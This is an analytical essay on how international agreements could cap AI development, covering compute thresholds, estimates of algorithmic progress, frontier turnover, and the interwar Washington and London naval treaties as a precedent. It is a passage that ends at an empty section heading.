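# Setting arms limits on AI when the frontier moves every few months

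## What arms limits count, and what an AI limit could count

Arms limitation is an agreement among states to keep their weapons below some level or to give up some kinds of weapon altogether. It is part of arms control, which also includes inspections, hotlines and rules about how armed forces may behave. States have limited battleships, long-range missiles and missile defences in this way, usually through a treaty that sets a maximum number of ships, tons or launchers.

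Several groups have drafted international agreements that would put such a number on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals, of which four named a figure and four dealt only with how to check one. Any figure is hard to keep current, because developers need less computing power each year to build a system of a given ability, and the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given date, moves within months. A number set at the frontier when diplomats sign an agreement may be well behind the frontier by the time the agreement takes effect.

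### What a limit needs

A reference entry, *Arms Control and Arms Race*, gives arms control three main aims: to make war less likely, less destructive, and cheaper to prepare for. Which limits serve the first aim depends on what one thinks causes wars, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that any theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of war's causes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how people with different theories want different limits, though they may sign the same treaty for different reasons. People who blame arms industries and militarist culture want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want to restrict those weapons and leave defensive ones alone, while people who blame particular aggressive states want terms that hold those states back.

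So a limit has to count something connected to the danger, even if something harmless would be easier to count. It also has to be definable in advance. No outside authority can force a state to keep an arms agreement, so states generally rely on reciprocity, with each complying as long as the other does. That works only if both sides agree on what the limit means before either approaches it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that others can check, puts clearly defined limits first among the conditions under which arms control tends to succeed.

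The other side must also be able to check compliance. The standard account of this problem comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, and if they would expose enough military secrets, the state may prefer to pay for an arms race. The problem is worst when what is banned looks like what is permitted and is deeply embedded in ordinary industry, because inspectors must then look closely at a great deal. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI, which fits that description well. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, though it leaves more room for an agreement limited to the development of superintelligence.

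### Quantity and quality

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalition of states", arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Because the definition requires interaction between the two sides, Huntington did not count the United States' naval expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which was not a response to any rival.

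A state in an arms race can add strength by building more of the weapons it already has or by replacing them with better ones. A quantitative limit caps how many weapons a state may hold, while a qualitative limit caps how good each weapon may be, for instance by restricting its size or banning a new type.

Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war than qualitative ones, partly because the side with more resources and resolve eventually pulls ahead for good, which gives the other side a reason to fight while it still can. France and Germany matched each other's armies soldier for soldier from the 1870s, and when France reorganised its army in 1889, Germany added 20,000 men the next year. Innovation makes a lasting lead harder to keep. In the 1850s France's navy was about two-thirds as strong as Britain's, but France switched early to steam and by 1858 had as many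 fast steam ships of the line as Britain, 29 each. It then moved first on ironclads, and in May 1861 had fifteen built or building to Britain's seven. Britain was ahead again by 1866. Britain later introduced the Dreadnought, an all-big-gun battleship that made older ships obsolete. It had led Germany by 63 to 26 in the old type, but led by only twelve to nine in authorised ships of the new type. Huntington wrote of qualitative superiority, "Once achieved it is always lost." Rival laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after.

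His other reason was domestic. A quantitative race takes ever more money and men from civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to the rival to justify it, whereas a qualitative race mostly replaces old weapons with new ones. British naval spending fell from about £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, while Britain was introducing the Dreadnoughts.

The historical support for this is thin. Huntington listed thirteen races, and the editors who reprinted his essay in 1987 classed four of the five that ended in war as purely quantitative and the fifth as mixed. But those five races led to only two wars, the World Wars, so they are hardly independent trials, and two other races that the editors classed as quantitative ended peacefully. Later scholars argued about the more basic question of whether arming leads to war at all. Michael Wallace found a strong link in 1979,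 but critics attacked both his index of arms races and his choice of disputes. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the link again and reported that it held regardless of which index or set of disputes she used.

Huntington thought disarmament agreements close off one area of competition and push rivals into others, and seldom disarm anyone. The main question about an agreement is therefore where it pushes them. He found that agreements lasting five years or more had generally restricted numbers, because governments can control numbers far more easily than the course of science. A cap on numbers pushes rivals to compete through innovation, which he considered safer than the competition in numbers that a ban on innovation encourages. He warned that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles "might well be disastrous" if it set off a race in aircraft and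 bases.

Whether this advice suits AI depends on what one fears. Huntington feared war between two rivals, and innovation reassured him because it kept them evenly matched. Someone who fears what a very capable AI system could do, whoever controls it or if no one does, will not want an agreement that pushes competition into making systems more capable. The nearest AI equivalent of a cap on numbers is a cap on chips, which would naturally lead developers to look for methods that get more out of each chip.

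### Compute, training and inference

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts the parameters to improve its results. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

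That total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and it would take some 53,000 of them to reach 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, in the same time. In practice chips run slower because they wait for data and for each other. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the chips used to train one language model averaged 21 percent of peak speed in the main phase of training. At that rate, reaching 10^25 in a week would take around 250,000 chips. The paper's total for its own model, added up phase by phase, was 5.7 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^25 at which extra duties begin in European law.

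The main phase of training, pre-training, gives a model its general knowledge. Post-training then makes the model more useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. For EngGPT2, post-training used well under 1 percent of total training compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning, the most common form of post-training, usually takes around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, but that figure may not hold for today's frontier models. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They would still leave post-training out of the count because developers repeat it many times on the same model, whereas the EU's AI Act includes it. Two parties could therefore agree on a compute limit but disagree about whether it covers post-training.

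Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. It also uses compute, and a user can get better results by using more of it, either by letting the model reason for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this inference-time scaling. Because of it, a model's abilities are not fully settled when training ends.

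### Four things an AI limit could count

Training compute is the usual candidate. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model, so it is fairly easy to define and verify. It is a less reliable measure of danger. Compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts what the model can do, which predicts risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that better methods may force very frequent updates of any threshold, and advises against using training compute alone. A limit on training compute could also miss models that gain abilities through extra computation at inference. In a hypothetical example, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would take 10^26 operations of training in a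 model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that does more computation at inference.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency gains come gradually and that a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. Both views can be right, because gradual erosion does a great deal of harm only if nobody can change the threshold quickly.

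A limit could instead count chips, or the clusters of chips that developers link together for large training runs. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably pick out a site that draws 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though that figure comes from a single open study and assumes nobody is hiding the site. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used, and the same cluster can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers. As training methods improve, developers can train the models a limit is meant to prevent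 on these smaller, harder-to-find clusters.

Measured capability comes closest to the danger itself. If the worry is a model that can break into computer networks, a limit can refer to a test of that ability. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, which is late for a prohibition, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that testers should report a curve of performance against inference compute instead of a single score; if the curve is still rising when the test ends, the testers have found only part of what the model can do. A developer trying to stay under the limit may also be able to lower the test score without making the model much less capable. And a foreign inspector would need access to the model, which brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman described.

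The last candidate is a rate of growth. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2023, and an agreement could in principle limit that to twofold, or stop growth for a period. The parties would not have to agree on which level is dangerous, which is an advantage when nobody knows. But a limit on growth still needs a measure, and it has the weaknesses of whichever measure it uses. It also tends to suit whoever is ahead. Huntington observed this pattern in several proposals for an arms "holiday". Russia, with the largest army in Europe, suggested in 1899 that nobody increase military budgets for five years, and Winston Churchill repeatedly offered Germany a pause in shipbuilding between 1912 and 1914, when Britain led. The Germans objected that the Russian plan would leave Russia free to build railways towards their border, which worried them more than extra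 soldiers would have.

### Ceilings and triggers

The same number can be used as a ceiling, above which an activity is forbidden, or as a trigger, above which the activity stays legal but duties such as reporting or testing begin. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposed ceilings on training compute vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of the four proposals with a ceiling also set a trigger below it.

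The thresholds that governments have adopted trigger duties when crossed. Ansari's survey covers the EU's rule, an American reporting requirement that is no longer in force, and a non-statutory British scheme. All three apply to training compute but not to inference.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds of this kind as an "initial filter", but their argument does not extend to ceilings. They argue that a crude measure should carry light consequences. A model that crosses the threshold is examined more closely, and if the tests find it harmless, the developer can drop the extra precautions. A misplaced threshold therefore wastes some effort or misses some models, and the regulator can correct for it later with better evidence. A ceiling attaches the heaviest consequence to the same crude measure, with no further test that could clear a harmless model. It forbids harmless work if it is too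 low, and permits what it was meant to prevent if it is too high or out of date. An arms limit still needs a ceiling, because requiring a rival to test its own model and file a report gives little protection against what the model can do.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compute ceiling of 10^25 but accepts that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk and that better methods will make the limit less effective over time. It therefore proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit. The ceiling's value would depend largely on how quickly the panel acted, and it would work only if states that had agreed to one limit were willing to be bound by the next.

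## How fast a fixed AI limit goes out of date

A limit on training compute can become too lax over time as developers learn to produce a dangerous capability with less compute than the limit allows. This undermines both triggers and ceilings. The limit can also become too broad, which is mainly a problem for triggers. As ordinary commercial models grow past the limit, a duty meant for a few exceptional models comes to apply to dozens of unremarkable ones.

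The EU's trigger of 10^25 operations stays fixed while training runs grow, so more models cross it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models that appeared to cross it at the end of 2024. Some models below the trigger are also now much better than older models above it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, scores about 147, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.2 × 10^24, a fifth of GPT-4's and well below the trigger.

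The two problems need opposite fixes. One proposal, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Erben and colleagues, would raise the trigger to 10^26. That would ease the burden on developers of ordinary models, but it would also leave more of the capable, efficiently trained models unexamined.

### The erosion formula

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If a limit starts at T0 operations, then to keep the same capability out of reach after t years it has to come down to

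T(t) = T0 / g^t

Central estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60. The table applies four of them to a limit of 10^25 operations. The last column shows how long sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take to perform the number of operations in the column before it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for sixteen H100s to perform 10^24 operations, and the table's times are based on that figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely.

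| g | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time on 16 H100s to reach the two-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 27 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | about 7 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | about 4 weeks |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 days |

Sixteen chips would take twenty years to perform the original 10^25 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold each year (g = 16), those chips could reach the same capability in a month with the methods available two years later, and sixteen chips are far too few to detect by satellite.

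Researchers also describe this process using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If efficiency grows by a factor of g = 3 each year, a run of 10^25 operations two years after that date counts as 9 × 10^25 operations of effective compute. An unchanged limit stated in raw operations therefore loosens by a factor of g^t after t years.

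The revision lag is the time between when a limit needs to change and when a new one takes legal effect. If the lag is L years, the old limit is g^L times too high on its last day in force. At g = 3, a six-month lag makes it 1.7 times too high, and a two-year lag makes it 9 times too high. At g = 16, the same lags make it 4 and 256 times too high. The first version of a limit also has a lag. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects its own proposed agreement to take effect one to two years from now, and this is one of its reasons for choosing a ceiling as low as 10^24.

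Drafters can allow for the lag by setting the limit lower than present methods require, by the same factor of g^L, but the limit would then forbid some harmless work at first. They would also have to guess g, and any error compounds each year. If they assumed 3 and the true figure was 16, a limit meant to last two years would still be about 28 times too high at the end.

### How researchers estimate g

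The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and measured how badly each model predicted the next word, a quantity called loss. Earlier work had found that loss falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D), roughly as

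L = A / N^α + B / D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added a steady yearly improvement to this formula, as though each parameter and each word of data became more valuable every year. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two improvements together give the saving in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That works out at a factor of nearly 3 a year, and between about 1.8 and 5.3 at the ends of the interval.

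This estimate is best read as history, because its data stop in 2023, before models that reason at length, and the study deliberately left out post-training. One of its authors later conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study also has a statistical weakness, since it treats every laboratory's methods and data as equally good at any given date. Correcting for that might make the estimated progress faster or as much as nine times slower. The same newsletter uses updated data to give a wider interval for the estimate, 1.5 to 64 a year.

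Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought the estimate closer to the present. Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for long trends, because new models soon score close to full marks on them. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which became the basis of the ECI. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score depends on the gap between them, following an S-shaped curve that passes through 50 percent when C equals D. They then related capability to training compute F:

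C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

To find k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but share the same training recipe. They had enough data on only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an estimate of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the exponent, small changes in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone, with a k of 0.20, give 4, and the Llama 3.1 models, with a k of 0.12, give 20. Across all three families, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When the researchers tracked the models with the best b instead of the most capable models, they got 9, with a range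 of 3 to 40. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimates come from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The author takes a score on a widely used index of ten benchmarks, finds the first model to reach it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate at which the compute needed for that score falls. The author repeats this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment is 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. After also considering other studies, the author estimates a rate of about 20× a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

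Some of the lines rest on only two or three models, so their slopes vary widely. The slope is about 30,000 a year at a score of 45 and 2.1 at a score of 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges that a model that used an unusual amount of compute can start a line too high, and that any error that understates a later model's compute will steepen it. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained most of the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable, and predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about thirteenfold by September 2026. The author had predicted twentyfold. These predictions may be hard to check because, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress,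 a later version of the index re-scored only the newest models.

A more recent pair of models fits the lower MIRI figure. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. In April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute needed for a score of about 150 fell almost sevenfold in eight and a half months, or about fifteenfold a year. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models and Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

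The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI post measures how quickly others can match a capability once someone has shown that it is possible. Followers know what to aim for and can train on the leading model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained this way because they wanted to know how much methods had improved. The MIRI post also includes gains from post-training and scores each model at its highest reasoning effort, both of which raise the rate.

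The right figure for an arms limit depends on what the limit is meant to stop. If the aim is to keep an existing capability from spreading, the catch-up rate applies, and 16 is a better guide than 3. If the aim is to prevent something that no model can yet do, there is no leading model to learn from, and the slower frontier rate is probably closer. Epoch's newsletter gives a compromise of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though its author admits that the answer might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites lower figures from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed about 4 in 2025, and from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found about 3 based on the falling price of running models.

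The formula also assumes that g is the same for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In Epoch AI's account, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the study attributes 72 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data.

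If that is right, a low limit would go out of date more slowly than a high one, because small runs gain less from new methods. Updates to the limit would also be harder to schedule. If progress comes in rare jumps, a limit that falls by a fixed percentage each year will be too strict for long periods and then suddenly far too lax. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so results for larger runs are extrapolated. The experiments also did not test gains from better data, which Epoch's author thinks explain much of the recent progress.

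### Who gains from greater efficiency

Falling training costs help both the leading developers and those behind them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an access effect, in which more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. Both effects occur because better methods reduce the number of operations needed and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

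Because the effects arrive together, the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and are the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Smaller developers reach the same capabilities later. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this delay. Governments could require the leaders to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, and the leaders could use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before attackers do. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, which Pilz and colleagues suggest may be true of biotechnology. The lead can also shrink when there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the best developer has almost no advantage there.

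A compute ceiling would stop leading developers from pulling ahead by spending more on a single training run, but they could still find better methods. It also would not stop chips from getting cheaper, so more and more developers could afford to train right up to the ceiling.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. On those figures, freezing training compute would remove a little under half of the annual gain. But the estimate for fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the share of the gain that would continue could be anything from less than a fifth to about nine-tenths. That share might also shrink over time, because researchers need large experiments to learn which new methods work at scale. According to Epoch's newsletter,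 many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones.

### What a count of training operations misses

GPT-5 shows how loosely training compute can track ability. OpenAI released it about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI reports that it performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. The gap is even larger in Epoch's table of models, which lists 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and gives GPT-5 a slightly higher ECI score. Both compute figures are speculative, but if they are roughly right, a limit of 10^26 would have covered Grok 4 and not GPT-5. The gap came from a difference in how efficiently the two companies trained, not from a fivefold improvement discovered in that month, so a single compute limit would have bound xAI much more tightly than OpenAI.

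Much of the difference between models now arises outside the main training run, partly from letting models reason for longer at inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute can usually replace about 99 percent of training compute. That is the same hundredfold saving as in Ansari's hypothetical example, provided that the user supplies the extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the saving in training could be even larger for mathematics and coding, but would take far more inference. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

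Papers differ on whether this makes a training limit useless. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large clusters can produce them, and an agreement would already be monitoring those clusters. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argues that the inference usually costs too little for this to matter, citing an experiment in which a language model produced working attacks on software for about $24 each. Barnett's reassurance would apply to a task that needs a whole data centre, such as running thousands of automated researchers, but not to one that a small group can buy for tens of dollars.

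Post-training improves models slightly in some cases and greatly in others. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by only about 2 percent once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute. But Epoch's newsletter cites an estimate that training early reasoning models to reason raised their scores on science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. Companies publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate how fast it is improving, so published values of g probably leave out part of the progress since 2024.

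A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which researchers call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators should assume that reusing a model in this way reduces the compute needed by up to about tenfold.

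Distillation helps a small model approach its teacher's capabilities, but it does not by itself take anyone past the best existing model. If a treaty banned large training runs but left existing large models in use, developers under the limit could quickly approach the level of those models, but progress beyond it would be slower. The protection such a limit gives therefore depends heavily on how capable the best models are when it takes effect.

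### Turnover at the frontier

A threshold defined by the best current model, or by its capabilities, goes out of date as quickly as new models overtake that one. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

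Some of those changes may mean little. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, and the margin of error on each is several points wide. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can change older scores. The upward trend is more certain than the ranking of the top models. The latest figure, from Globaia's chart of the index, is 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That would be an unusually large jump, and Globaia asks whether it is a one-off.

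How soon other developers catch up matters more to an arms limit than which company leads. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That is slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. These gaps are based on benchmark results, and developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, so the real gaps may be somewhat larger.

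Even so, four months is short compared with the time governments need to reach an agreement. If a capability turned out to be dangerous and the parties took a year to lower a ceiling, open-weight models with that capability would probably be available long before the new ceiling took effect. Lowering it would not recall them. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A late revision can still keep developers from training something worse, but to contain the model that prompted it, the parties would have to act before its developer published the parameters.

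## Battleship limits between the world wars

The five largest navies limited their battleships by treaty from the early 1920s until the end of 1936. One rule capped the size and guns of each ship, and another capped each country's total. The maximum size, 35,000 tons, did not change for sixteen years, although naval engineers kept finding ways to get more out of a ship of that weight. AI developers would likewise find ways to get more out of a fixed amount of training compute, and would do so much faster.

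### The race before the treaties

Before 1906 a typical battleship carried four 12-inch guns and many smaller ones. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service that year, carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire as many heavy shells at a distant target as two older battleships. Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than those ships, so its captain could choose the range at which to fight. Navies soon measured their strength in dreadnoughts, and Britain's large lead in older ships lost most of its value.

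A cap on numbers does little to stop an arms race unless the things it counts stay roughly alike. If Britain and Germany had agreed in 1905 to cap the number of battleships, both could have kept the agreement and still raced by replacing old ships with dreadnoughts.

The race that led to the treaties began during the First World War. The US Congress authorised ten battleships in 1916 and three more in 1917, enough to bring the American navy level with Britain's by 1923 or 1924. Japan was building ships of almost 40,000 tons, and Britain planned new battlecruisers, fast ships with battleship guns. All three governments worried about the cost. According to *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* (National WWII Museum), Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a military benefit in accepting limits, because the United States would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese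 interests in the Pacific.

### The Washington Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It defined a capital ship as any new warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had a gun larger than 8 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). This included battleships and battlecruisers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the treaty also capped each country's total capital ship tonnage.

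| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Equivalent in 35,000-ton ships | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The limits on total tonnage and ship size depended on each other. A country limited only in total tonnage could have built a few giant ships that outclassed everyone else's, as *Dreadnought* had, while a size limit alone would have let it build as many 35,000-ton ships as it could afford.

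With a few exceptions, the treaty also barred its signatories from starting capital ships for ten years, until November 1931. After that, they could build new ones only to replace ships that had reached 20 years old, though work on a replacement could start when the old ship was 17. The United States gave up 26 existing or planned ships, Britain 24 and Japan 16.

The drafters expected navies to improve the ships they kept. They allowed each ship up to 3,000 tons of added protection against aircraft and submarines but, with a few exceptions, barred changes to the side armour and main guns. The United States nevertheless altered the guns of its *Nevada* class to point higher and so fire farther, and the British argued that this broke the treaty.

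Article XXI of the treaty dealt with technical change. It required the United States to arrange a conference "as soon as possible after the expiration of eight years" from the treaty's entry into force. The parties would consider what changes, if any, the treaty needed to meet "possible technical and scientific developments". The article did not change any limits automatically, so the existing ones would stay in place until the parties agreed on new ones.

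The treaty took effect in August 1923, which put the review in the second half of 1931 at the earliest. The powers revised the limits before then, at a conference in London in 1930, and again at a conference in 1935–36, which they held because the existing limits were about to expire. Reviewing the limits after eight years was reasonable for battleships, because the treaty assumed a service life more than twice that long. The same interval would be useless for a compute ceiling, because even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, the ceiling would be about 6,600 times too high after eight years.

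### What made the limits workable

Battleships were few and easy to see. The treaty listed by name every capital ship that each country could keep, 70 in all. Only large shipyards could build new ones, and the work took years. Britain laid the keel of *King George V* in January 1937 and commissioned the ship in December 1940. A rival that learned of a new battleship in the first year of construction therefore still had time to protest, negotiate or start building its own.

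The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it authorised, started and finished a replacement ship, and give its displacement and main dimensions. The parties also agreed not to build oversized warships for foreign customers, so a country outside the treaty could not order one from their yards.

Outsiders could count ships much more reliably than they could weigh them. In 1934, while the Washington limits were still in force, Italy began two battleships that ended up weighing more than 40,000 tons, about a sixth over the maximum. This gave Italy somewhat better ships but not a new kind of weapon, so the agreement could survive some such cheating. A ceiling on training compute could survive a similar excess, since a sixth more compute makes little difference to a model.

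Tight budgets also restrained shipbuilding. Congress kept the American navy well below its treaty limits for much of the period, which suggests that the United States would have built fewer ships than it had planned in 1916 even without an agreement.

### Competition moves to other weapons

The Washington Treaty limited warships smaller than capital ships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not cap each country's total. Navies competed in cruisers instead, and designed many of them, known as treaty cruisers, up to both limits.

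The treaty signed in London in April 1930 shows how far the 10,000-ton maximum for cruisers had become the normal size. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, allowed the United States eighteen cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches, totaling 180,000 tons, an average of exactly 10,000 each. Britain's fifteen could average about 9,800 tons and Japan's twelve about 9,000. A ceiling on training compute would probably have the same effect, because developers would have every reason to use all the compute it allowed.

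The United States, Britain and Japan tried to extend the limits to cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. They succeeded in 1930 partly because Britain's Labour government agreed to keep 50 cruisers, though the Admiralty had long required 70, as *British Naval Policy* recounts. The three countries also accepted totals for destroyers and submarines. All five treaty powers agreed to start no replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, except for a few that France and Italy already had the right to build.

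The 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Italy, Japan, France and Britain soon produced small torpedo boats or sloops to take advantage of this. The treaty also closed a gap in the Washington Treaty, which had defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards a country's total. The new definition covered carriers of any size.

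The treaties most clearly redirected effort into a newer weapon with aircraft carriers. The Washington Treaty allowed each country to convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Both Japanese ships were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. No naval treaty of the period limited the number or performance of aircraft.

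It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused. Navies were already interested in aircraft and would have built some carriers anyway. But the treaties made large hulls available for carriers and left few other uses for them. Huntington expected arms agreements to redirect competition in this way.

### Clauses that raised the limits

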